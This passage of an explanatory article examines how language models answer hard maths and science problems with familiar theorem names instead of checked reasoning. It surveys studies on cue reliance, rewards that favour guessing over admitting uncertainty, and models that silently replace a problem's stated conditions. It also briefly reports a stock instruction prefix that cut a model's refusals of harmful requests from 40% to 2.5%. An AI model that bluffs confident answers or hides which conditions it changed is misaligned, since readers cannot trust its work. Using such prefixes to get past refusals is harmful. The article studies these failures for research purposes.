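# Familiar technical phrases in place of reasoning: how language models solve, or seem to solve, hard mathematical and scientific problems

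## What it means to use a phrase in place of reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones), computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues explain that language models process numbers and mathematical symbols in the same way as words.

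A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. According to Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the idea goes back to 2022, when researchers found that models answer simple logic and mathematics problems better if the prompt asks them to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to produce such text routinely. Researchers still disagree about whether the trace records how a model reached its answer, but nobody disputes that these models can do serious mathematics, since one of them solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, in May 2026.

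Sometimes a model responds to a hard problem with a familiar technical phrase, such as the name of a theorem or a standard method, where the problem needs a derivation or at least a check that the theorem or method applies. We can call this "substitution." The result can read just like a solution, because real solutions also contain such phrases.

### A theorem without its conditions

One question from a first course in analysis is whether every continuous function on the open interval (0,1) is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed numbers. A solver answers, "Yes, by the extreme value theorem."

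The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, one that includes both of its endpoints, reaches a largest and a smallest value, so it is bounded. These conditions on the function and the interval are the theorem's hypotheses, and the theorem can be applied only when they hold. The interval (0,1) leaves out its endpoints, so the theorem does not apply there. The function 1/x is continuous at every point of (0,1), but it grows without bound as x approaches 0, taking the values 2, 10 and 1000 at 1/2, 1/10 and 1/1000.

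The proof shows why the endpoints matter. Suppose a continuous function f were unbounded on a closed, bounded interval. Then for every whole number n, the interval would contain a point where the size of f exceeds n. Because the interval is bounded, this sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to some point c. Because the interval is also closed, it contains c, so continuity forces the values of f along the subsequence to converge to the finite value f(c). But those values grow in size without limit, which is a contradiction. On (0,1), the argument fails at only one step. The points can converge to 0, where f is undefined, so continuity doesn't force the values to approach a finite limit.

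The one-line answer skips that step. The words "continuous", "interval" and "bounded" are enough to suggest the theorem, and would suggest it just as strongly if the interval were closed. Cues are features of a problem's wording or form, like these words, that suggest a familiar method whether or not it applies.

Suppose another solver notices the open ends and tries to deal with them. This solver argues that for any small positive number h, the interval [h, 1 − h] is closed, so the theorem gives a bound there. Every point of (0,1) lies in such an interval if h is small enough. The solver concludes that the function is bounded on all of (0,1).

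This is also a mistake, but of a different kind. The bound depends on h. For 1/x it is 1/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks, so no single bound covers the whole of (0,1). The solver has treated a separate bound for each interval as one bound for all of them. This is a reasoning failure, meaning a real attempt to derive the answer from the problem's conditions that goes wrong at some step. Both solvers answer "yes", so a grader who sees only the final answer cannot tell them apart.

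### Missing knowledge and fair citation

A solver may also lack the relevant fact. Someone who had wrongly learned that the extreme value theorem applies to all bounded intervals would write the same sentence as someone who used the theorem's name without checking its conditions. Asking separately what the theorem requires can distinguish the two. A solver who answers "a closed, bounded interval" knew the condition but failed to apply it to the problem. If the answer leaves out "closed", the solver has learned the theorem wrongly.

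A solver can cite a known result without proving it, since mathematics would be unworkable if every proof started from the axioms. For example, consider whether every *uniformly* continuous function on the open interval (0,1) is bounded. (Uniform continuity is stronger than continuity: for any tolerance, there is a single distance such that any two inputs closer than that distance have values that differ by less than the tolerance.) The answer is yes, because such a function extends to a continuous function on the closed interval [0,1], and the extreme value theorem shows that the extension is bounded, so the original function is too. This solution can cite the theorem without proof because it first extends the function to a closed interval, as the theorem requires. A solver who answered only "yes, by the extreme value theorem" would be right but would have skipped the extension. Using a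 phrase in place of reasoning can thus produce a correct answer, which is part of why it is hard to detect.

For a citation to be fair, then, the theorem must exist, it must state what the solver claims, and its hypotheses must hold in the case at hand. *QED* (2026), a paper on a system that generates proofs for open problems, reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models contained some error when no dedicated verifier checked them. Models had invented some of the theorem statements, and some sources did not contain the claim. A reader can catch these errors fairly easily by looking up the source, but that check can miss a real theorem used where its hypotheses do not hold. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, treat such misuse as an implicit form of premise smuggling, their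 term for asserting as background knowledge, without proof or citation, a claim that the conclusion depends on.

A gap in a written solution is not enough to show that the reasoning was missing or wrong, since mathematicians leave out calculations that they expect the reader to fill in. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) sensibly classes one missing calculation as a fault of exposition unless a later calculation turns up a mathematical problem. The same caution applies to a phrase such as "by a standard argument". The solver may be able to write out the argument on request, or may not have one.

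### Human precedents

Teachers knew of this failure long before language models existed. In *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America*, Feynman (1963) described advanced students who could immediately recite Brewster's law. Under this law, light reflected off a material is completely polarised at the angle whose tangent equals the material's refractive index. Feynman then asked the students what would happen if they looked through a piece of polaroid at sunlight reflecting off the bay and rotated the polaroid. None of them knew, and when they tried it, they cried out in surprise as the reflections grew brighter and dimmer.

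Water is a material with a refractive index, so the students already knew the answer. According to Feynman's memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997), they could recall what they had learned when they heard the keyword "Brewster's Angle", but not when they were told "Look at the water". In a clearer case from the memoir, a student in an oral examination correctly worked out how a sheet of transparent material displaces a ray of light. Feynman then asked him to imagine looking through a glass book at something on the table, and to say what would happen to the image if the book were tilted. The student replied that the image would turn through twice the angle of tilt. Feynman asked whether he was confusing the glass with a mirror, and he said no. He did not see that the calculation he had done minutes earlier answered the new question.

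Younger pupils do something similar with arithmetic. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain is. About 78% combined the numbers to give an age, such as 36. The children may have known that this made no sense. In a mathematics lesson, two numbers and a question mark are strong cues to calculate, and a pupil who supplies a number is usually doing what the teacher wants.

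*Guessing the Teacher's Password* (Yudkowsky, 2007) centres on that incentive. In its example, a metal plate stands beside a radiator, and the plate's far side feels warmer than its near side. A teacher asks why, and a student offers, "Because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky objects that the phrase does not lead the student to expect anything in particular. Someone who used the diffusion equation, the mathematics of heat conduction, would find that it does not predict a warmer far side, and would have reason to be puzzled. Yudkowsky allows that "heat conduction?" can be a good first thought, provided the student goes on to ask what it implies and whether it fits the plate.

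### Recognising a pattern and checking it

The classic study of physics problem-solving suggests that a solver can both match patterns and reason, although critics of language models often say that the models do only the first. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems by their visible contents, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped them by the governing law, such as conservation of energy. In a follow-up, one novice filed two problems under "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although the main principle in each was conservation of momentum.

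When Chi and colleagues asked two physicists to think aloud, the physicists started from cues in the problem, as novices do. One of them, on average, proposed a governing principle after reading a fifth of the problem. Unlike novices, she then checked that the principle applied. In a problem about a block that falls from a height X onto a spring, the words "dropped" and "height" suggested the conservation of energy. She read on for the features that the principle requires, such as clear starting and final states and no energy lost to friction, and settled on it only when she had found them.

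A novice with the same problem wrote one formula for the force of gravity on the block, F = Mg, and another for the magnitude of the spring's force, F = kx, and set them equal. That gives the compression at which the block would rest on the spring. The problem concerns the greatest compression, which comes from conservation of energy. If X is the distance the block falls to the top of the relaxed spring and d is the greatest compression, then Mg(X + d) = ½kd². The novice's equation does not include X, so it gives the same answer even if the block falls from twice as high.

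These samples are very small, and the contrast between experts and novices is less clear than the 1981 study suggests. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave sorting tasks to three whole classes and reported findings that contrast with those of the 1981 study. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mostly on deep structure but did clearly worse when problems shared misleading surface features, so expertise seems to reduce the influence of these features but not eliminate it.

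Everyday judgement depends even more on cues. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested people and 46 language models on short scenes. In one, the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. 79% of participants correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but when stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% got it right, although the stew was on the table too. Models showed the same kind of sensitivity to content, and Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if such errors prove that models do not reason, they prove the same about people. That seems right, but the errors can still do harm, and the study used everyday scenes rather than proofs. Studdiford and Lupyan also note that people often need diagrams or pen-and-paper procedures, which serve as a check, to succeed at formal tasks.

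### Conditions or cues

Researchers disagree about whether language models "really" reason. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to the former. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes a more formal case for scepticism. A language model maps each stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and its training rewards likely continuations without enforcing logical consistency. This is a good reason to expect no guarantee of valid inference, but a weaker reason to deny that valid inference ever happens, since a conventional theorem-proving program on a computer with finite memory can also be described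 as moving from state to state by fixed probabilities (all of them 0 or 1).

An easier question is whether the output depends on the problem's conditions or only on its cues. The conditions are the facts that determine the correct answer, such as the missing endpoints, the height of the drop, or the stew's place on the table. As a working criterion, a phrase has replaced reasoning if the output depends only on the cues. Testing this requires comparing versions of a problem. If the solver is using the conditions, its answer should change when someone closes the interval, and stay the same when someone rewords the question but leaves the interval open.

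Højer states both halves formally. Under "transformation invariance", a rewording that preserves the logic should shift the model's probabilities by at most a small amount ε. Under "inferential invariance", when a conclusion follows from the text by a rule of logic, the model should give that conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ, and should keep doing so under rewording. The rewording half gets most of the attention. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), for example, calls resistance to surface changes a critical attribute of robust reasoning. But a solver who answered "yes, by the extreme value theorem" to every question about continuous functions would score perfectly on any test of rewording, and only a change in the conditions would expose the failure.

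A solver can pass this test with a stock response. It may have met the open-interval question so often that it has learned "open interval, so try 1/x", and it passes because its answer does depend on the endpoints. The same solver may fail when asked about continuous functions on the half-line x ≥ 0, which is closed but not bounded. The function f(x) = x is continuous there and grows forever, but nothing about the half-line suggests 1/x, and the word "closed" suggests the extreme value theorem. Because a solver can depend on one condition and ignore another, passing shows dependence only on the conditions that someone has varied.

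## Why training leads models towards familiar phrases and methods

Researchers have proposed five reasons why a model might rely on cues, all concerning how developers train and test it. Experiments support two of them: models favour text that is common in their training data, and they tie sentence patterns to subjects. A short mathematical argument supports a third, that the usual scoring rewards guessing, and models do guess often. The other two, that reinforcement learning ignores unproved steps and that published mathematics leaves steps out, are plausible but inferred from how training works. The evidence for all five bears on substitution only indirectly, because it comes mostly from ciphers, factual questions and simple sums rather than proofs.

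*Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning by language models, describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Researchers call the result a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely.

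### Frequent continuations

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models are pretrained to predict Internet text, they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

One task was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To decode a message, a solver shifts every letter back by that number, whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sequence of words, but only 13% when it was a low-probability one. When the task was to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

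GPT-4 was also more accurate on familiar tasks. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". For the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent and has the right number of words. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, it gave 457.6 instead of the correct answer, 490.2.

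For example, suppose a model's work on the letters favours the correct sentence over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times more common in text. A model that multiplies these odds will favour the ordinary sentence by 5 to 1. If its work on the letters favoured the correct sentence by 1000 to 1, it would choose the correct sentence by 10 to 1. If models combine evidence this way, frequency matters most where their working is weakest, so it should matter a good deal in hard proofs.

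Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems did not fully remove the effect in an early version of o1. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on this model and found that its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The familiarity of the task mattered much less than in the earlier tests. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, which is a much rarer task.

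Scores that high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also tended to produce a longer reasoning trace when the correct answer was unlikely text. They concluded that training for reasoning reduces a model's sensitivity to probability but might not remove it.

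Both studies tested models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the percentages are out of date. The tasks also have a fixed procedure, so a solver never has to choose a theorem. But the same bias would explain the answer "by the extreme value theorem" to the question about the open interval, because textbooks so often use those words near "continuous", "interval" and "bounded". The experiments make it reasonable to expect such a bias in proofs, though they did not measure it there.

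### Sentence patterns

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a question's grammar alone, like a technical word, can cue an answer. Its main example is "Where is Paris located?", an adverb followed by a verb, a proper noun and another verb. The paper calls a frequent sequence like this a syntactic template. If nearly all the training questions with this template are about countries, a model could learn to name a country whenever it sees the template. It might then answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammar but makes no sense.

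To control what the models had learned, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 factual statements derived from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact its own template. For example, one statement about a country took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They kept the wording vague so that its meaning would not reveal the subject.

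They then replaced the template's words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same parts of speech, and asked the models to complete the resulting statements. They also tried paraphrases with different grammar, and combined each kind of fact with templates from other subjects. The largest model's accuracy was as follows.

| Change to the wording | Subject's own template | Another subject's template |
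|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Putting the same fact into another subject's template cut accuracy by more than half, although the vague wording meant much the same. Replacing words with antonyms should have changed the meaning, but it made almost no difference to accuracy. With random words, the three fine-tuned models gave the correct answer only 13% to 24% of the time. That is a much weaker result than the Paris example suggests, although Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often still gave the correct answer when the question was complete nonsense.

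The fine-tuning also tied each kind of fact to a single template, a much tighter link than in ordinary text, so Shaib and colleagues tested some models without fine-tuning them. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short texts and the instructions used synonyms, its accuracy was 0.69 on familiar templates and 0.36 on others. But the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so some of the gap would appear in any model whose accuracy varies with wording. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm what data it had trained on. They also did not test reasoning models.

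Another of their experiments suggests that exact phrases can be stronger cues than grammar. A version of OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers put a stock instruction from a set of reasoning exercises before each request, the model refused only 2.5%. When they replaced the instruction's words with synonyms but kept its grammar, the model refused 36%.

Mathematical problems also have stock wording, such as "Let f be a continuous function on [a, b]". A model could plausibly learn to associate this wording with a method. The experiments show that such associations can form and can override meaning, at least in fairly small models, but the experiments did not cover proofs.

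### Rewards for the final answer

Asperti and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning, the reward often comes only at the end of an answer, so the intermediate steps receive no explicit feedback. Suppose a training problem asks whether every uniformly continuous function on (0,1) is bounded, and the reward depends only on the answer "yes". A model that writes "yes, by the extreme value theorem" gets the same reward as one that first extends the function to the closed interval. Training then makes the whole rewarded answer more likely, including the unchecked use of the theorem.

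The same sentence earns no reward if the problem asks about functions that are merely continuous, because the correct answer is then "no". How much training discourages the habit therefore depends on the mix of problems. If a familiar theorem's hypotheses hold in 95 of every 100 problems that suggest it, a model that never checks them can still earn 95% of the reward. Checking can add at most 5 percentage points, and mistakes in the checks could cancel that gain.

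Developers also train models to give answers that people like, using a reward model that predicts which answers human judges will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that these judges often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. An answer that names a theorem sounds more confident than one that admits the theorem may not apply.

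These incentives are real, but their effect on proofs is an inference. Reasoning models sometimes override a problem's stated conditions, which could result from these incentives or from a bias left over from pretraining. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one only for final answers and the other for valid steps as well. They could then compare how often each copy used a theorem without checking its hypotheses.

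Rewards can also depend on the steps of a solution. Asperti and colleagues describe methods that evaluate each step, and others that use a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. A proof assistant accepts the use of a theorem only if the proof also establishes the theorem's hypotheses. Human graders give similar but less strict feedback when they take marks off for steps justified only as "trivial".

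### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that cannot tell whether a theorem applies could say so, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0.

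Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both answer the same 60 correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. The cautious model scores 60 and the guessing model scores 70, despite its 30 wrong answers. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the guessing model's score would fall to 40, below the cautious model's 60.

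Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the penalty to match a stated level of confidence, t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. With ordinary scoring, t is 0, and it always pays to guess.

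In a study of ten popular benchmarks, including several in mathematics and science, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. On some benchmarks, another language model grades the answers and can mistake a confident wrong answer for a correct one, which rewards bluffing even more.

Models make errors even before this kind of scoring affects them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. The effect is clearest for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact hypotheses of a rarely cited theorem may be hard to learn for a similar reason, although, unlike a birthday, they can often be worked out from the theorem's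 proof.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on such a test, but this does not show that the tests cause models to guess. For that to be true, developers must also train or select models for high scores on these benchmarks. Developers probably do, since the benchmarks decide the public rankings, but Kalai and colleagues do not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

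Models do guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual recall called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly for which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Astra's accuracy was also 4 percentage points higher. On the current version of the test, from October 2026, the lowest rate is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

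These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that answered 70% of questions correctly and guessed on half of the rest would give wrong answers to 15% of all questions. A low rate does not prove that a model knows a lot, since LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. But the wide range of rates shows that next-word prediction does not always lead to a high rate of guessing.

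The test's overall score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, although the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Models can raise this score by knowing more or by guessing less, so the improvement does not show that penalties changed their behaviour. The questions are also about facts, whereas a solver who bluffs in a proof may know the theorem and be unsure only whether it applies.

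### Gaps in published mathematics

According to Asperti and colleagues, even highly rigorous proofs in ordinary language typically omit large amounts of logical detail. When a published proof has only "it is well known that" or "by a standard argument" in place of the argument itself, a model pretrained on it can learn where mathematicians tend to use the phrase without learning the argument.

Next-word prediction would favour using a familiar phrase over giving the argument it stands for. If a published proof says "by compactness" at some point, a model predicts the text better by producing that phrase than by writing out the omitted argument, even if the argument is correct. The same phrase might seem just as natural in a new problem, whether or not an argument supports it.

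The evidence for this explanation is an observation by Asperti and colleagues about mathematical writing, which they use to explain why it is hard to turn ordinary proofs into formal ones. They do not test how the omissions affect a model. Researchers could test this by training one model on proofs as published and another on the same proofs with the gaps filled in, then asking both to justify their "standard" steps. The result is hard to predict, because the training data also contains textbooks, worked solutions and computer code, where authors spell out the steps.

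### Evidence that models learn procedures

If models only retrieved familiar text, the training documents that mattered most for a calculation should contain its answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple linear equations, the slope of a line through two points, and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

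The most reliable way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changed. Doing this for each of the 5 million documents in the sample would take far too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation from calculus. It estimates how the model's parameters would shift if one document counted for slightly more in training, and how much that shift would change the probability of the model's answer.

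For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Yet a document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions too, even though their numbers differed. This correlation was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Many of the influential documents explained how to do the calculation, and code was especially common in the influential documents.

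This is good evidence against the idea that models just look up answers, at least for simple sums. Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so they could have missed more influential documents. They think this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the steps, and those answers had little influence. They also say that models may retrieve answers in other cases and that their reasoning can be brittle.

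A model that has learned a procedure can still substitute it for reasoning by applying it where it does not belong. Two of the influential documents, for example, contained the formula for slope, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). One was a computer program that used the formula only after checking that the line was not vertical, since a vertical line would make it divide by zero. The other was a multiple-choice exercise that gave the formula without the check, so a model could learn the method from it without learning when the method applies.

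In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied what further training adds to a base model. To identify operations such as verifying a result or going back to try another approach, they sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into between 5 and 15 categories, based on the network's internal activity during each sentence. For each category, they found a pattern of activity that could make the base model perform the corresponding operation when added to the model's own activity.

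They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model decided when to trigger each operation. On one set of school mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. Across three sets of problems and four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model while altering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. When the researchers triggered operations at random in two of these hybrids, they closed between 20% and 28% of the gap, down from about 77%.

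But for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning traces, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues think that imitation teaches new operations, but they acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right patterns in the base models. The hybrid depends on the reasoning model to choose each operation, so the experiment does not show that a base model could solve these problems unaided.

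The study suggests that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from models learning when to use abilities that the base model already has. If so, substitution could occur partly because a model that can check a condition fails to do so when it recalls a familiar method. Better rewards might correct that without teaching the model any new mathematics. The study did not test this, because it graded final answers, and a solution that skipped a check but reached the right number received full credit.

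## Experiments in which the familiar method no longer works

To test whether a model relies on cues, researchers can change one condition of a familiar problem so that it looks almost the same but the familiar method gives a wrong answer. We can call this change a "method-changing edit" and the two versions a "matched pair". A model that only follows the cues should give the old answer to the new problem, so that particular error is evidence that it relies on them. An answer-preserving edit, which only rewords a problem, can't provide this evidence because the old answer is still correct.

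In studies from 2025 and the first half of 2026, almost every model did worse on problems edited this way, and many of the errors came from using the original problem's method. Two common objections are that an edit can make a problem harder and that a reader may fairly take an odd question for a misprint. Both have some merit, but neither explains all the results.

### Competition problems with a changed condition

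Suppose ten people sit around a round table, and an organiser picks three of them at random to give a presentation. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbours, so the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. Now suppose the three present in a specific order, and we want the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second sits next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, and the one in the middle must present second, which happens a third of the time, so the probability is 1/36.

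Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second problem 20 times. It was right half the time. In 30% of its mistakes, it treated the new condition as the old one and gave the original answer, 1/12. This suggests that the model followed the original solution, since a slip in arithmetic could produce almost any fraction. But a student who had never seen the original could also get 1/12 by noticing that the three must be neighbours and forgetting about the order. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how often solvers unfamiliar with the original make the same mistake.

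The original is one of 279 problems that Huang and colleagues took from the hardest level of MATH, a widely used set of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students made a simple edit and a hard edit to each problem, changing as little text as possible. Both edits changed the answer, but only the hard edit made the original method fail. The simple edit was usually to a number. The researchers tested 18 models without letting them run code. Four of the results, from February 2025, were as follows.

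| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals, but these edits often made the problems harder for any solver. Some raised the degree of a polynomial, and others made a number so large that checking every case was no longer practical. A model that reasoned properly throughout could still lose accuracy on these problems, so the size of the drop doesn't measure substitution.

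Huang and colleagues examined errors on the hard edits of problems where the model had solved the original or the simple edit. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, they estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of such errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since o1-mini failed about 21% of the hard edits, memorised methods would account for failures on fewer than one in ten hard edits. The other errors included wrong calculations, missed cases and gaps in knowledge. These rough estimates suggest that in early 2025 models often used memorised methods that no longer worked, but that this was not the main reason these models failed.

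### Edits that make a problem easier

Difficulty is a much weaker explanation for a wrong answer when the edited problem is easier than the original. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes one such pair. In the original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the edited version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

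Yan and colleagues collected 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly from brain teasers and children's puzzles. Each pair had an original problem and an edited version, which had to require a completely different solution and have only one reasonable answer. In April 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the edited problems, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% and 23%. Across more than 20 models, the average drop was 52 percentage points. No model scored above 15% on the 32 edited problems that had no solution, such as finding the one ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance.

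Another 57 pairs used images, many of them famous optical illusions. Some OpenAI models did very well on the original images but worse than their rivals on the edited questions. GPT-4o fell from 87% to 15%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 58% to 34%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to identify the well-known effect behind an image. Recognising the effect may have helped them answer the original question but led them to overlook the change in the edited one. That would be similar to using a theorem's name without checking its conditions, although the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

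Models may get some edited problems wrong because they take the edits for misprints and answer the question they think the writer meant to ask. For example, a question that asks when two cars driving apart will meet looks like a misprint. To test this explanation, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the edited problems from 30% to 41%, but the average drop across all models only shrank from 52 points to 47, so perceived misprints seem to explain some of the errors but probably not most of them. The instruction also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, and some models refused to say whether a game was fair because the question didn't define fairness.

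### Models that replace a stated condition

Reasoning traces from another study show models explicitly dismissing a condition as a mistake. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) edited Fibonacci's puzzle about a growing population of rabbits so that the first pair is "permanently infertile" and the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another problem included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

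The full set has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. Jang and colleagues used it to compare reasoning models with similar models that didn't produce a long trace, sometimes the same model with reasoning turned off. On the puzzles, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 68% to 37% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 73% to 53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% with or without reasoning.

To check whether the reasoning models had simply misread the questions, the researchers had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether they reflected the problem's actual conditions. Among the responses that passed this check, Qwen3-32B was still much less accurate with reasoning (38%) than without it (74%). The reasoning model often seems to have taken in the unusual condition and later abandoned it.

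Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning trace to 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy from 30% to 51% on edited problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but lowered it from 73% to 29% on the original problems. The model needed a longer trace to solve the originals, but on the edited problems the extra length gave it more opportunity to return to a familiar solution.

Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the problems contained no typos. The most effective of three versions of this hint raised its accuracy on the edited AIME problems from 30% to 43%, far below its 73% on the originals. This supports Yan and colleagues' finding that suspected misprints only partly explain the drop.

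A solver can reasonably suspect a misprint, as long as it tells the reader. An answer that began "If you meant temporarily infertile" would let the reader correct the mistake. A grader who checks only the final answer would mark that response wrong along with one that silently replaced the condition, so these scores probably count some fair responses as failures.

### Riddles with the trick removed

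In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave matched pairs of riddles to people as well as models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, something lives if you feed it and dies if you give it water, and the answer is fire. In the edited version, water makes it "thrive", so the answer is no longer fire but a plant or some other living thing.

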